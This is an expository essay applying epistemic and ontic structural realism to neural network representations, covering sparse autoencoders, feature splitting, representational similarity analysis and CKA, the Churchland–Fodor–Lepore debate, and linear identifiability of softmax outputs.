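# Epistemic and Ontic Structural Realism about Neural Network Representations

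## Features, activations and structural realism: the background

Structural realism is the view in the philosophy of science that successful theories get the relations among unobservable things right, even where they are wrong about what those things are. The epistemic version concerns what we can know, and the ontic version concerns what exists. Philosophers developed both with physics in mind. For artificial neural networks, the two views bear on whether the correct description of what a network represents could be a list of individual features or consists only of relations.

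### Activations and feature directions

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers. A layer consists of simple units, its neurons, and each neuron responds to the input with a number, its activation. The responses of one layer to many inputs fill a table X, the activation matrix, with one row per input and one column per neuron. If the layer has d neurons, each row is also a point in a d-dimensional space, the activation space. Real layers often have thousands of neurons, but two are enough for an invented example:

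| Input | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paris | 3 | 4 |
| Rome | 4 | 3 |
| banana | −4 | 3 |

One way to describe this table is to pick a direction, such as v = (0.6, 0.8), and compute how far each row extends along it. Paris scores 0.6 × 3 + 0.8 × 4 = 5, Rome scores 4.8 and banana scores 0. A researcher who saw the same pattern over thousands of inputs might conclude that v is a feature direction for "is a city", meaning a single vector whose coefficient measures how strongly that feature is present. A relational description instead records how close together the inputs lie. Paris and Rome are 1.4 apart, while banana is 7.1 from Paris and 8 from Rome. Representational similarity analysis (RSA) and centred kernel alignment (CKA), two standard methods for comparing networks, use tables of pairwise comparisons like these.

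*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) lists four things that researchers mean by "feature": a single neuron, a linear direction, an entry in a learned dictionary, and a node in a circuit (a part of the network that causally explains some behaviour). The word is also ambiguous in another way, which Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) describe in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* using a distinction from the philosophy of mind. "Feature" sometimes means the vehicle, which is the thing inside the network that carries information, and sometimes the content, which is the property in the world that the vehicle represents, such as being a curve or being the Golden Gate Bridge. It is safest to use "feature" for the property that a network represents and "feature direction" for the vector.

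The hypothesis that features correspond to directions in activation space is called the linear representation hypothesis. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, states it in two parts. Projecting an activation onto the right direction approximately measures the strength of the feature, and adding or subtracting that direction changes the network's behaviour to match. The strong version covers every concept, so that any activation is roughly a weighted sum of feature directions, while the weak version covers only some concepts.

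The evidence favours the weak version. Simple linear classifiers can detect many concepts from activations, and researchers can often push a model towards a behaviour by adding one vector. But Barez and colleagues also cite many representations that no single direction describes well, including the curved sets of activations that researchers call feature manifolds. They conclude that the hypothesis is a useful approximation in some settings but not a universal law. They also caution that even when a direction successfully steers a language model towards or away from refusing a request, it may be only part of how the network represents refusal, and other structures may represent it too.

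In the hidden part of a multilayer perceptron (MLP) block, a standard component of a language model, a nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately. The neuron axes are therefore privileged, because the network's computation treats them differently from other directions. No operation singles out particular axes in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information from layer to layer, so feature directions there may point anywhere.

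### Sparse autoencoders

Even if the linear representation hypothesis is true of a network, researchers still have to find the directions. The dominant method since about 2023 has been the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small second network trained on the activations of the first. Lewis Smith's 2024 essay *the strong feature hypothesis could be wrong* traces the approach to the linear representation hypothesis and to superposition, the idea that a network represents many more features than it has dimensions. A space of d dimensions can hold only d mutually perpendicular directions but far more nearly perpendicular ones, and a network could use those with some interference between features.

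An SAE takes one row x of the activation matrix and first encodes it as a longer list of numbers,

z = σ(xW + b),

where W and b are learned weights and σ is a nonlinear function. The list z has m entries, typically several times as many as there are neurons. Most of them must be zero. The most direct way to arrange this is to keep the k largest entries and delete the rest, and Barez and colleagues give common values of k from 32 to 150. The SAE then reconstructs the original activation from the few entries that remain:

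x ≈ zD = z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₘdₘ.

The matrix D is the dictionary. Each of its rows dⱼ is a direction in activation space, and zⱼ is the amount of that direction in x.

The original method has no fixed k. Training instead minimises ‖x − zD‖² + λ‖z‖₁, the squared reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total size of the entries of z. A penalty on the number of nonzero entries would express the aim better, but its derivative is zero almost everywhere, so gradient-based training cannot optimise it. With the size penalty, the SAE could lower the penalty without making z sparser, by shrinking every entry of z and lengthening the rows of D to compensate. Researchers prevent this by fixing the length of each row at one.

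Dictionary methods produce a set of unlabelled vectors. A person or another language model then names each vector by looking at the inputs that activate it most strongly and guessing what they have in common. Finding a plausible name does not establish that the network was using that direction. Barez and colleagues point out that dictionary methods can recover interpretable features even where there is no superposition to undo.

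The size of the dictionary also affects which features researchers find. An SAE for the invented layer above might have two dictionary entries, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), and be allowed to use only one at a time. Paris and Rome both activate the first entry, which looks like a "city" feature, and the reconstruction of Rome is off by 1.4. If the dictionary gains a third entry, (0.8, 0.6), Rome moves to it with no error, and the old "city" entry responds only to Paris. The larger dictionary has a Paris feature and a Rome feature but no city feature. Researchers see this in real models and call it feature splitting. As Williams and colleagues note, researchers have no principled basis for choosing between the finer and the coarser list, and many regard this as a defect only because they assume that one true decomposition exists.

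The distances between Paris, Rome and banana are the same throughout. This gives some support to the view that the relations are the real content, but the stability is easy to get in this example because the distances come directly from X and no one has had to estimate them by a rival method.

### From the ether to the electromagnetic field

Philosophers of science are familiar with cases where the entities a theory postulates change while the relations stay the same. Scientific realists believe in the unobservable entities that our most successful theories posit, such as electrons. Their best-known argument is the no-miracles argument. Hilary Putnam wrote that realism is "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism*, 2007). If nothing much like electrons existed, it would be an astonishing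 coincidence that calculations about them keep giving correct results.

The main argument against scientific realism comes from the history of science. Larry Laudan argued in 1981 that many theories were successful even though, by current lights, their central terms refer to nothing. His list, which Stathis Psillos reproduces, includes the crystalline spheres of ancient astronomy, the humours of medicine, phlogiston in chemistry and caloric, the supposed fluid of heat. Laudan reasoned that present theories are no different in kind, so we should expect their central terms to turn out to refer to nothing as well. Realists usually reply that the argument should consider only mature theories that predicted something new. This only partly answers Laudan, because the caloric theory and the ether theory of light both meet those conditions.

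John Worrall's 1989 paper on structural realism tried to do justice to both arguments, and its central case is the ether. In the early nineteenth century Augustin Fresnel took light to be a vibration in an elastic solid, the ether, that fills all space. From this he derived how much light a surface reflects. Let i be the angle at which a ray meets a sheet of glass and r the angle at which it continues inside, both measured from the perpendicular. For one of the two polarisations of light, the ratio of reflected to incoming amplitude is, up to a sign,

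sin(i − r) / sin(i + r).

For Fresnel, the amplitude was how far particles of ether swing from side to side. James Clerk Maxwell's theory later replaced the ether's vibrations with oscillations in an electromagnetic field, and physicists eventually gave up the ether. In Maxwell's theory the amplitude is the strength of an electric field, but the formula is the same.

Worrall concluded that "the continuity is one of form or structure, not of content". Fresnel was wrong about what light is, but his success was no miracle, because he had the relations right. Worrall credits the idea to Henri Poincaré, who had said much the same at the start of the twentieth century. Some realists defend Fresnel by saying that "ether" had referred to the electromagnetic field all along. Because he located the continuity in structure, Worrall was unimpressed by this defence, since keeping the word does not make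 an elastic solid resemble a field.

Frigg and Votsis (2011), in *Everything you always wanted to know about structural realism*, set the argument out in premises. Only a theory's mathematics and the empirical interpretation of its terms survive a change of theory. The mathematics encodes the structure of whatever the theory is about. Survival is a reliable guide to at least approximate truth, and failure to survive is a reliable guide to falsity. The conclusion is that we should believe theories' claims about structure but not their claims about the nature of unobservable things.

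Fresnel's equations carried over intact into the later theory, which Worrall accepts is rare. More often the old equations reappear as a limiting case of the new ones, as Newton's equation of motion does in general relativity. Worrall thinks this is enough continuity. Michael Redhead, who was sympathetic to structural realism, was less sure, because in the move from quantum to classical mechanics, quantities for which the order of multiplication matters become quantities for which it does not, and it is hard to call that the same structure.

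Psillos objected instead that equations without any interpretation predict nothing. He added that Fresnel also relied on assumptions, such as the conservation of energy, which Psillos counts as non-structural and which Maxwell's theory kept. Frigg and Votsis reply to the first point that structural realists of Worrall's kind never gave up a theory's observable content, and restrict themselves to structure only for what nobody can observe. This seems right as a reading of Worrall, and it matters for networks because the line between observable and unobservable falls in an unusual place there.

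### Two theses about networks

Some passages in Worrall's paper suggest that unobservable things have natures we cannot discover, while others suggest that there is nothing to discover beyond their relations. James Ladyman separated these two readings in 1998 and argued for the second. On the first, epistemic reading, we can learn from science how unobservable things are related, but we should suspend judgement about their natures. On the second, ontic reading, relational structure is all there is or, in weaker versions, is at least as basic as the things that stand in the relations.

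Two corresponding theses about a network would be these:

- **Epistemic:** researchers can know the relations among a network's activations, but not what its individual features are in themselves.
- **Ontic:** there are no individual features beyond the structure.

The invented layer illustrates the difference. Someone who holds the epistemic thesis can allow that the network really represents either "city" or "Paris" and "Rome" separately, and that nobody will ever be able to tell which. For someone who holds the ontic thesis, there is no fact about which it represents, because the two dictionaries are two ways of writing down one set of relations. The dispute is about features, not about whether neurons or activations exist.

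Both theses are reconstructions, and the analogy behind them is imperfect. Unlike the ether, activations can be observed, since anyone with access to a model can print every number in X. If anything about the network is unobservable in the relevant sense, it must be something else, perhaps which directions the network uses as units or what they represent. A defender of the epistemic thesis has to say what is hidden and why. The historical argument also needs a counterpart to the succession of scientific theories. Rival dictionaries for the same layer are the obvious candidate, but they can coexist, and a larger dictionary does not refute a smaller one the way Maxwell's theory refuted Fresnel's.

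### The direct literature

Very few authors have defended either thesis about networks by name. Discussions of structural realism in machine learning tend to address other questions. For example, *Against All Likelihood* (2026) has a section on "the structural realist argument" that draws on Worrall and Poincaré. Its lesson for machine learning is that a model should capture the unobserved mechanisms that stay constant across situations, not merely the observed states. This proposal concerns what networks should learn about the world and leaves open how a researcher should describe what a given network has learned.

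Much the same is true of the debate over the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, Huh and colleagues' conjecture that independently trained networks come to represent things in similar ways. They linked it to convergent realism, the view that successful theories gradually reveal the structure of the world. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) accepts that representations may converge but disputes the inference to a single underlying reality, partly because some of the apparent agreement may come from spurious correlations. This debate treats the network as the theory and the world as its subject, whereas the two theses above treat the researcher's catalogue as the theory and the network as its subject, and one can be a realist at either level without being one at the other.

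The nearest thing to a survey of opinion is *Bridging Philosophy and Machine Learning* (Culcu, 2025), a study of whether machine learning researchers implicitly take structuralist positions when they write about representations. Culcu searched four databases for work published between 2005 and 2025, found 27 papers that met the basic criteria, narrowed these to 10 based on abstracts and citations, and analysed 5 in full. Culcu classified the papers by whether the author treats neurons and features as things in their own right or as mere nodes, whether the author takes structure to be discovered or imposed, and, if discovered, whether it is an empirical pattern or an abstract mathematical object. Three of the five papers were classified as "structural idealism", the view that structures are human constructs that serve prediction and organisation. Of the other two, one was classified as eliminative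 structuralism and one as non-eliminative structuralism, so none were classified as structural realism.

Culcu concludes that machine learning has overwhelmingly adopted a pragmatic, instrumentalist outlook, but the sample of five papers is too small to support this. If three in every ten papers in the field were structural realist, a random sample of five would still contain none about one time in six. The sample also wasn't random. Culcu required roughly 20 citations a year and, as the paper admits, technical content that a single researcher without narrow expertise in the subfield could follow. This "comprehension filter" works against the technical papers most likely to show a view about features or geometry. The five that passed are Lipton's 2016 essay on interpretability, a 2019 survey of interpretability methods, a 2017 paper on machine learning and realism, a 2020 paper on reasoning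 with ontologies, and a 2020 review of explainable reinforcement learning. None of them extracts a dictionary of features or compares representational geometries, and all predate the work on sparse autoencoders in language models.

One person did all the coding, without a second reader, and at least one judgement looks doubtful. Culcu classes Lipton as believing that structure is imposed, based on a passage saying that people want interpretations because the formal objective of training does not match what users care about. But a person could accept that claim and still think that the network has a definite internal structure for researchers to discover.

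The categories do not match Worrall's and Ladyman's either. Culcu defines structural realism as the view that structures exist independently in nature and that science discovers them, which leaves open whether we can also know the things that stand in the relations. The epistemic view has no category of its own. The ontic view, at least in its strongest form, is closest to what Culcu calls eliminative structuralism, on which only structures exist and entities are mere nodes. One of the five papers fell into the eliminative category.

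## Representational geometry: what is left when the axes are dropped

A relational description of a layer must be made exact before anyone can say whether it leaves something out. The usual way to do this is with the layer's representational geometry, the pattern of distances among its responses to a set of inputs. Part of its appeal is that researchers can compare two brains, or a brain with a computer model, without deciding which neuron in one corresponds to which neuron or unit in the other. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013) make this point in *Representational geometry* and add that such matching is difficult and generally requires a separate set of data.

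### Distances and similarities

In RSA, a researcher computes the distance between every pair of rows of the activation matrix X. For n inputs, these distances form an n × n table with zeros on its diagonal. Neuroscientists call this table a representational dissimilarity matrix. The researcher then makes a second table from another system's responses to the same inputs and computes the correlation between the two tables' corresponding entries. A correlation near 1 means that pairs of inputs that are far apart in one system are also far apart in the other.

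Shifting, rotating or reflecting all the points together leaves every Euclidean distance unchanged. So does relabelling the neurons, because it only reorders the terms in a sum of squares. Doubling every activation doubles every distance, which changes the table of distances but not its correlation with another table.

CKA starts from similarities instead. The researcher centres X by subtracting each neuron's average over the inputs, and then computes XXᵀ, another n × n table. Its entry for inputs i and j is the dot product xᵢ · xⱼ of their rows. This is positive if the two inputs push the layer away from its average response in similar directions, and negative if they push it in opposite ones. The distances follow from the dot products:

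‖xᵢ − xⱼ‖² = xᵢ · xᵢ + xⱼ · xⱼ − 2 xᵢ · xⱼ.

Because the data are centred, a similar calculation recovers the dot products from the distances, so the two tables contain the same information.

Let Y be the centred activation matrix of another layer for the same inputs. It needs the same number of rows as X, but it can have any number of columns. Linear CKA is

CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of a matrix's squared entries. In this form CKA looks like a comparison between neurons, since YᵀX has one entry for each pairing of a neuron in one layer with a neuron in the other. But ‖YᵀX‖² is equal to the sum of the products of corresponding entries in XXᵀ and YYᵀ, and ‖XᵀX‖ is equal to ‖XXᵀ‖. CKA is therefore the cosine of the angle between the two similarity tables, with each table treated as one long list of numbers.

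The invariances follow quickly from this. To rotate or reflect the points, multiply X by an orthogonal matrix Q, meaning one for which QQᵀ is the identity. Then

(XQ)(XQ)ᵀ = XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ,

so the similarity table does not change, and neither does CKA with any other layer. A matrix that merely reorders the neurons is orthogonal too, which takes care of relabelling. Multiplying X by a constant c multiplies both the numerator and the denominator of CKA by c², and the two factors cancel. Stretching some directions more than others is a different matter and generally does change the score. Researchers disagree about whether it should, and some would abstract further still, as Lin and Kriegeskorte (2024), in *The topology and geometry of neural representations*, do when they move from geometry towards topology.

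XXᵀ preserves everything in the centred X except the orientation of the axes. If a second layer with the same number of neurons has the same similarity table, its centred activations are XQ, where Q is a rotation or reflection. Suppose that projecting X onto a direction v gives each input's score for "is a city". In the second layer, the direction Qᵀv gives exactly the same scores, because XQQᵀv = Xv. A whole dictionary can be rotated in the same way. If an SAE reconstructs X as zD, then zDQ reconstructs XQ with the same error and the same sparsity. Dropping the neuron axes therefore loses the information about which directions are the neurons but keeps the features, at least if features are directions that need not line up with neurons.

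### Four points before and after a rotation

In a simple example, a layer has two neurons, and its activations for four inputs form a square around the origin. The rotation turns the square by 45 degrees.

| Input | Neuron 1 before | Neuron 2 before | Neuron 1 after | Neuron 2 after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 1 | 0 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| B | 0 | 1 | −0.71 | 0.71 |
| C | −1 | 0 | −0.71 | −0.71 |
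| D | 0 | −1 | 0.71 | −0.71 |

Both before and after, neighbouring corners such as A and B are √2 apart, and opposite corners such as A and C are 2 apart. Each neuron averages zero over the four inputs, so X and Y need no centring. XᵀX and YᵀY both have 2 in each diagonal entry and 0 elsewhere, so each has norm √8. The four entries of YᵀX are √2 or −√2, so ‖YᵀX‖² = 8. CKA is therefore 8 / (√8 × √8) = 1.

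Someone who named neurons by what excites them would nevertheless describe the two layers differently. Before the rotation, neuron 1 responds positively only to A. Afterwards it responds positively, and equally strongly, to A and D. If A and D had something obvious in common, neuron 1 would look like a detector for it in the rotated layer but not in the original.

Swapping rows in one layer, however, can change the scores. Suppose that in the original layer A and B trade places, with A at (0, 1) and B at (1, 0). The four points still form the same square, but A is now opposite D instead of C. CKA between this layer and the original is 0.5, and the correlation between their distance tables is −0.5. Both methods therefore compare labelled structure, in which each point is tied to a known input, rather than shape alone, so a researcher must still match inputs across layers but need not match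 neurons.

Rotation invariance also depends on the choice of distance. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe a popular alternative for RSA, the correlation distance, which is 1 minus the correlation between two rows across neurons. It removes differences in the overall level of activity, but that level is an average over neurons and so depends on the axes. In the original four-point layer, neuron 1 is one unit more active than neuron 2 for both A and D, so their correlation distance is 0. After the rotation, A activates both neurons equally, and the correlation is undefined. Such an extreme change is unlikely with thousands of neurons, but the correlation distance still depends partly on the axes.

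### Tuning, geometry and what an observer can decode

Neuroscientists traditionally describe a neuron by its tuning curve, which shows how its average response varies with some property of the stimulus, such as the orientation of an edge. A tuning curve is one column of the activation matrix X. In *Neural tuning and representational geometry*, Kriegeskorte and Wei (2021) explain how tuning relates to geometry.

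Tuning determines geometry, because the columns together give every row, and the rows give the distances. Different tunings can produce very different geometries. If each neuron responds only to a narrow range of orientations, two edges that differ by 30 degrees may excite entirely different neurons, so the responses to them are as far apart as the responses to edges that differ by 90 degrees. With broad tuning, the responses lie roughly on a circle, and those to edges 30 degrees apart are much closer together than those to edges at right angles.

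The geometry of a population's responses does not determine how its individual neurons are tuned. Kriegeskorte and Wei take a population of neurons with bell-shaped tuning curves, each with its own preferred orientation, and shift and rotate the responses. Each new tuning curve is a mixture of the old ones and can look quite unlike any of them, but the distances between responses stay the same. We therefore cannot tell from the distances alone whether the difference between two stimuli is concentrated in a few highly selective neurons or spread thinly over many.

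According to Kriegeskorte and Wei, the distances still determine how well an ideal observer could do. An ideal observer is a hypothetical decoder that makes the best possible use of a noisy response to work out which stimulus caused it. Suppose there are two equally likely stimuli and the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ in every direction. The best strategy is to guess the stimulus whose average response is nearer to the observed one. If the averages are a distance d apart, the guess is right with probability Φ(d/(2σ)), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With σ = 1, an ideal observer of the four-point layer would tell A from B 76% of the time and A from C 84% of the time, however the square is rotated.

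For larger sets of stimuli, this result requires the whole table. In one simulation, Kriegeskorte and Wei placed 30 stimuli along a line in the activation space of two neurons, then bent the line and finally folded it back on itself without changing its length. The distances between neighbouring stimuli stayed the same, and so did the Fisher information, which measures how well an observer can detect a small change in the stimulus. But the fold brought stimuli from opposite halves of the line close together, and the total information a response gave about the stimulus fell.

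The result assumes that the noise is Gaussian, equally strong in all directions and the same for every stimulus. If only the second assumption fails, researchers can first rescale the space to even out the noise, which amounts to replacing Euclidean distance with Mahalanobis distance. For neurons whose firing follows independent Poisson distributions, taking the square root of each response makes the noise approximately meet all three assumptions. Kriegeskorte and Wei say that how best to treat non-Gaussian noise that varies with the stimulus is unresolved.

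These assumptions suit brains better than artificial networks. A trained network normally produces the same activations every time it processes the same input, so an ideal observer could tell any two distinct points apart. The theorem is then of little use unless a researcher adds noise or restricts the decoder. For linear decoders, the equivalence of X and XQ is more useful, because the weights Qᵀw read from XQ exactly what the weights w read from X, and both have the same norm. But the network's own next step may not be linear, and where the neuron axes are privileged, as in the hidden layer of an MLP block, rotating the activations would generally change the output.

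Representational geometry does not support the epistemic thesis that we can know the relations but not the individual neurons' roles. Anyone who has X can read each neuron's tuning from its column, so the tuning is hidden only from a researcher who has discarded X.

### Churchland, Fodor and Lepore

Philosophers came to compare distances between representations through an argument about meaning. In the 1980s Paul Churchland proposed that a network's concepts are positions in its activation space, and that concepts are similar in meaning if they lie close together. In his early examples, a concept's meaning depended largely on the axes. Townsend (2023), in *Representation in Neural Networks*, describes one in which each axis of a colour space codes for a range of wavelengths, and a colour is a combination of values on those axes.

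Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore objected in 1992 that this leaves no way to say when two people, or two networks, have the same concept. Two points can be in the same position only if they are in the same space, and Fodor and Lepore held that a necessary condition for "the identity of state spaces is the identity of their dimensions". Comparing concepts across networks would therefore require showing that an axis in one means the same as an axis in the other, which raises the problem of sameness of meaning again. If the networks have different numbers of neurons, their axes cannot even be matched one to one.

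Aarre Laakso and Garrison Cottrell answered that the axes do not need to match. They accepted that a representation's meaning depends on its relations to other representations, but argued that we can compare those relations across networks. They computed the Euclidean distances between all pairs of hidden-layer responses in each network and correlated the two sets of distances, which is essentially what is now called RSA. They first presented the method, with a set of experiments, in a 1998 conference paper, *How Can I Know What You Think?*, and published their full reply in 2000.

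To try it out, Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort 627 colour samples into red, yellow, green, blue and purple. They encoded the samples in four ways, which they compared to species with different sense organs. Three used measurements of the light at 12 wavelengths, written as decimals, as binary digits or as a bump of activity over five input units. The fourth, called sequential, used only the three digits of the sample's place in a list that happened to be ordered by colour.

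For each encoding, they trained five networks with three hidden units, starting from different random weights. Correlations were above 0.87 between networks with the same encoding and above 0.8 between networks with different measurement-based encodings. They were somewhat lower when one of the networks had the sequential encoding. The decimal and bump versions of the inputs already had almost perfectly correlated distances before training, which makes the agreement among the measurement-based encodings less surprising.

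In a second experiment, Laakso and Cottrell varied the number of hidden units from 1 to 10. Networks with one or two failed to learn the task. Among the rest, the average correlation between networks of different sizes was 0.934 for both encodings. Hidden layers correlated much less with their own inputs, at 0.23 for the measurements and 0.33 for the sequential encoding, so they were not simply copying those inputs. However, the correlation between networks trained on measurements and networks trained on the sequential encoding was only about 0.3. Laakso and Cottrell thought shorter training was the most likely reason. There is therefore good evidence that networks of different sizes arrive at similar geometries from the same inputs, but much weaker evidence that networks with very different inputs do. The reply to Fodor and Lepore does not need high correlations, because it only requires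 that networks can be compared without matching their axes.

A single similarity score for a whole layer can hide which relations two networks share. Townsend repeated these experiments with similar results and then trained networks to recognise people from photographs, using one set of pictures of 10 people and another of 15. Among networks with 5 to 25 hidden units, the average correlation over all pairs of photographs was 0.83 for one set and 0.74 for the other. Townsend then averaged each person's photographs into a single prototype point, because Churchland had emphasised the distances between prototypes. For these distances the average correlation was only 0.07 in both sets. The networks all grouped photographs of the same person together, as the task requires, and this was enough to produce a high overall score. But they had almost nothing in common in which people they placed near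 each other. With 80 hidden units, the correlations for prototype distances were 0.81 and 0.82, so the problem is not universal.

Churchland welcomed the method. In 1998 he gave up the idea that the axes determine content and held that a point gets its content from its position relative to the other points and from its causal relations to things in the environment. Fodor and Lepore (1999), in *All at Sea in Semantic Space*, replied that he had changed the subject. The axes of a neural space are neurons, while the axes of a semantic space are properties that things can have. Matching brain states across different numbers of neurons would not automatically match their meanings, and they saw no argument that it would.

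Their counterexample concerns two people's concepts of a rock. One person thinks only about whether things are hard, black or heavy. The other agrees about rocks on all three counts but also thinks about how animate things are, and believes that rocks are more animate than turtles. The first person's space fits inside the second's, with rocks in the same place, yet their concepts of a rock seem different. This is a good objection to Churchland's suggestion of comparing concepts by finding a copy of the smaller space within the larger. It is weaker against Laakso and Cottrell's method, which uses distances in the whole space. Putting rocks far along an animacy axis would change their distances from bricks and turtles, and so change the correlation between the two people's sets of distances.

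Fodor and Lepore have a better point about where content comes from. Laakso and Cottrell had to assume that every point is labelled with the stimulus that produced it, and only the labels connect the points to colours. Churchland's appeal to causal relations concedes something similar. Fodor and Lepore ask why, if causes can settle what some representations are about, they should not settle it for all of them. The concept of a dog could then be about dogs because dogs cause it, and its position in the space would be irrelevant. Kriegeskorte and Kievit's account of what geometry is for suggests an answer. Later stages of processing can easily group inputs that lie close together and ignore the differences between them, so the distances affect how a system generalises from one dog to the next, even if they do not determine that the system is responding to dogs.

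## The epistemic view: only relational structure can be known

The epistemic view has three versions, which set different limits on how much we can know. The table follows the definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy and restates each as a claim about features.

| What we cannot know | What we can know | The claim about features |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The individuals | Their properties and relations | We can know everything a feature is like and does, but not which individual it is |
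| The individuals and their intrinsic properties | Their relations | We can know which inputs activate a feature and which features occur together, but not what any feature is in itself |
| The individuals, their properties and their relations | The higher-order pattern of those relations | We can know that some relation orders the features in a hierarchy, but not which relation it is |

The weakest claim, which concerns only individuals, does little to undermine a catalogue of features. If two features exchanged all their properties, nobody could tell, but every entry would still be correct. The claim about intrinsic properties matters more for networks, whatever a feature's intrinsic nature turns out to be.

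Bertrand Russell defended the strongest version of this view in 1927. He held that we perceive only the effects of physical objects, and that the relations among our perceptions have only their logical form in common with the relations among the objects. We could then know very little about the objects, because very different relations can have the same logical form. Frigg and Votsis give the example of three people ordered by height, three books ordered by price and three suitcases ordered by weight.

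Philosophers often state purely structural claims as Ramsey sentences, which replace each theoretical term with "there is something such that". The law that opposite charges attract becomes "there are two properties and a relation such that anything with one property bears the relation to anything with the other". A Ramsey sentence about a network might be "there are some features such that one is active on Paris and Rome but not on banana, and its activity makes the output 'Europe' more likely". In 1928 M. H. A. Newman objected that such claims are nearly trivial. In logic a relation is a set of pairs, and every set of pairs exists, so any collection with enough members has relations with any pattern. William Demopoulos and Michael Friedman later concluded that if a theory is consistent and gets the observations right, its Ramsey sentence is true as long as the world contains enough things.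 A Ramsey sentence about features would then add nothing to the observations except a minimum number of features. The usual reply is to count only natural or causal relations. This is easier for networks than for physics, because the weights supply definite causal relations, but anyone who replies this way claims to know which relations are involved and so gives up Russell's version of the epistemic view.

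### An argument from invariance

*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to defending the epistemic view of networks in print. An appendix discusses theorems about when a learner can recover the hidden variables behind its data. Typically the learner can recover them only up to some transformation, such as reordering and rescaling. Joshi and colleagues think structural realism fits this result better than the common description of it as an approximation to a list of true factors. On their reading, the theorems establish which relations the data determine, and the variables are just coordinates for expressing those relations, as Cartesian and polar coordinates express the same geometry. They take no position on what else exists, so their view is epistemic rather than ontic.

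One can reconstruct their argument about feature directions, though they do not set it out step by step. Unlike Worrall's, it does not depend on any structure surviving a change of theory or method.

1. Some transformations of activation space leave all the evidence about a network unchanged.
2. If a transformation leaves the evidence unchanged, the evidence gives no reason to prefer either of the two descriptions that the transformation connects.
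3. These transformations turn any set of feature directions into different sets.
4. So nobody can know that a particular set of directions is the right one.

The transformations in the first premise form the invariance group of the evidence, and according to this argument, researchers can know only what the whole group preserves. The size of the group depends on what counts as evidence. Frigg and Votsis distinguish two forms of the epistemic view. In the indirect form, we have direct access only to our own perceptions. In the direct form, we can know observable things fully and unobservable things only structurally. Someone who can see only a model's outputs is in something like the indirect position, while someone with the weights and activations is in the direct one.

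### What the outputs fix

Many networks, including most language models, end with the same operation, the softmax. The network turns an input x into a vector f(x), which is the last row of activations before the output. Each possible output y has a vector g(y) of its own, and the probability of y is

p(y|x) = exp(f(x)·g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x)·g(y′)),

where the sum runs over all outputs y′. Now take any invertible matrix A. Replace every f(x) with Af(x) and every g(y) with A⁻ᵀg(y), where A⁻ᵀ is the transpose of A's inverse. Then

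(Af(x))·(A⁻ᵀg(y)) = f(x)ᵀAᵀA⁻ᵀg(y) = f(x)·g(y),

so no probability changes for any input. The first premise is therefore true of outputs, and the invariance group contains every invertible linear map.

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, proved a converse. Suppose two networks of this form, (f, g) and (f′, g′), give the same probabilities for every input. For any two outputs a and b, the ratio of their probabilities must be the same in both. The sums in the denominators cancel, and taking logarithms leaves

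(g(a) − g(b))·f(x) = (g′(a) − g′(b))·f′(x).

Each pair of outputs gives one such equation. If the vectors have d dimensions and we choose d pairs whose differences are linearly independent in both networks, we can make these differences the columns of two matrices, L for the first network and L′ for the second. The equations become Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x). Both matrices are invertible, so the same linear map takes f′(x) to f(x) for every input x.

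This result is called linear identifiability. The diversity condition, which assumes that enough independent differences exist, requires at least d + 1 possible outputs. Language models have far more, because their vocabularies are much larger than their layer widths. Roeder and colleagues saw the theorem as good news for anyone who wants learned representations to be reproducible. A network's outputs constrain its last layer's activations much more than its weights. The weights can't be recovered from the outputs, because swapping two hidden neurons along with their connections changes the weights but not the outputs.

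Supporters of the epistemic view can welcome the theorem too, because it specifies what outputs reveal. Linear maps preserve which points lie on a line, which directions are parallel and which concepts a linear classifier can detect. *All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) shows that some of these relations correspond closely to behaviour. For example, under the diversity condition, the step from "easy" to "easiest" is parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" exactly when the log odds between the first two words are the same multiple of the log odds between the other two in every context.

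Marconato and colleagues also drop the diversity condition. If the differences between output vectors span only a plane in a three-dimensional space, the part of f(x) perpendicular to that plane never affects a probability. Two networks with identical outputs can then differ in that part in any way, including nonlinearly. Linear properties, such as detectability by a linear classifier, still hold in all the equivalent networks or in none, but only if they concern the part of the space that affects the output.

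Separately trained networks never have exactly the same outputs, so it matters whether the theorem still approximately holds when outputs differ slightly. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (2025) shows that it may not. Two networks can be arbitrarily close in KL divergence, the measure of difference that corresponds to the usual training loss, even though no linear map brings their representations close together. This can happen because very unlikely outputs barely affect the divergence, however far their vectors move.

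The 2026 paper proves that if two models have close logits (the dot products f(x)·g(y)), their representations are approximately linearly similar. But a small KL divergence implies a small logit distance only if every output has some minimum probability τ, and even then the bound on the squared logit distance is 4(log τ)²/τ times the divergence. With 100,000 possible outputs, τ is at most 0.00001 and the multiplier is at least 53 million, so the bound is too loose to be useful in practice.

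Nielsen and colleagues also trained "student" networks to imitate a "teacher" that classified pictures of birds. A linear classifier could read attributes such as crest colour from the teacher's last layer with 92% accuracy. Its accuracy was only 6%, barely above chance, for students trained to minimise KL divergence, although these students identified the birds slightly better than the teacher did. For students trained to match the logits, it was 72% or 75%, depending on the loss. The KL-trained students ended up further from the teacher than the others even in KL divergence, so the comparison doesn't cleanly illustrate the theoretical result. But it shows that a network can match another's accuracy while lacking most of the linear structure that made the other interpretable.

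### The outputs do not fix distances

The matrix A need not preserve distances, which is a difficulty for the view that the knowable structure is representational geometry. If the invented layer with Paris, Rome and banana is the last layer of a network, A could subtract seven times the second neuron's activation from the first neuron's. Adding seven times the first entry of each output vector to its second entry compensates for this change. For example, an output vector of (0.6, 0.8) for "city" becomes (0.6, 5).

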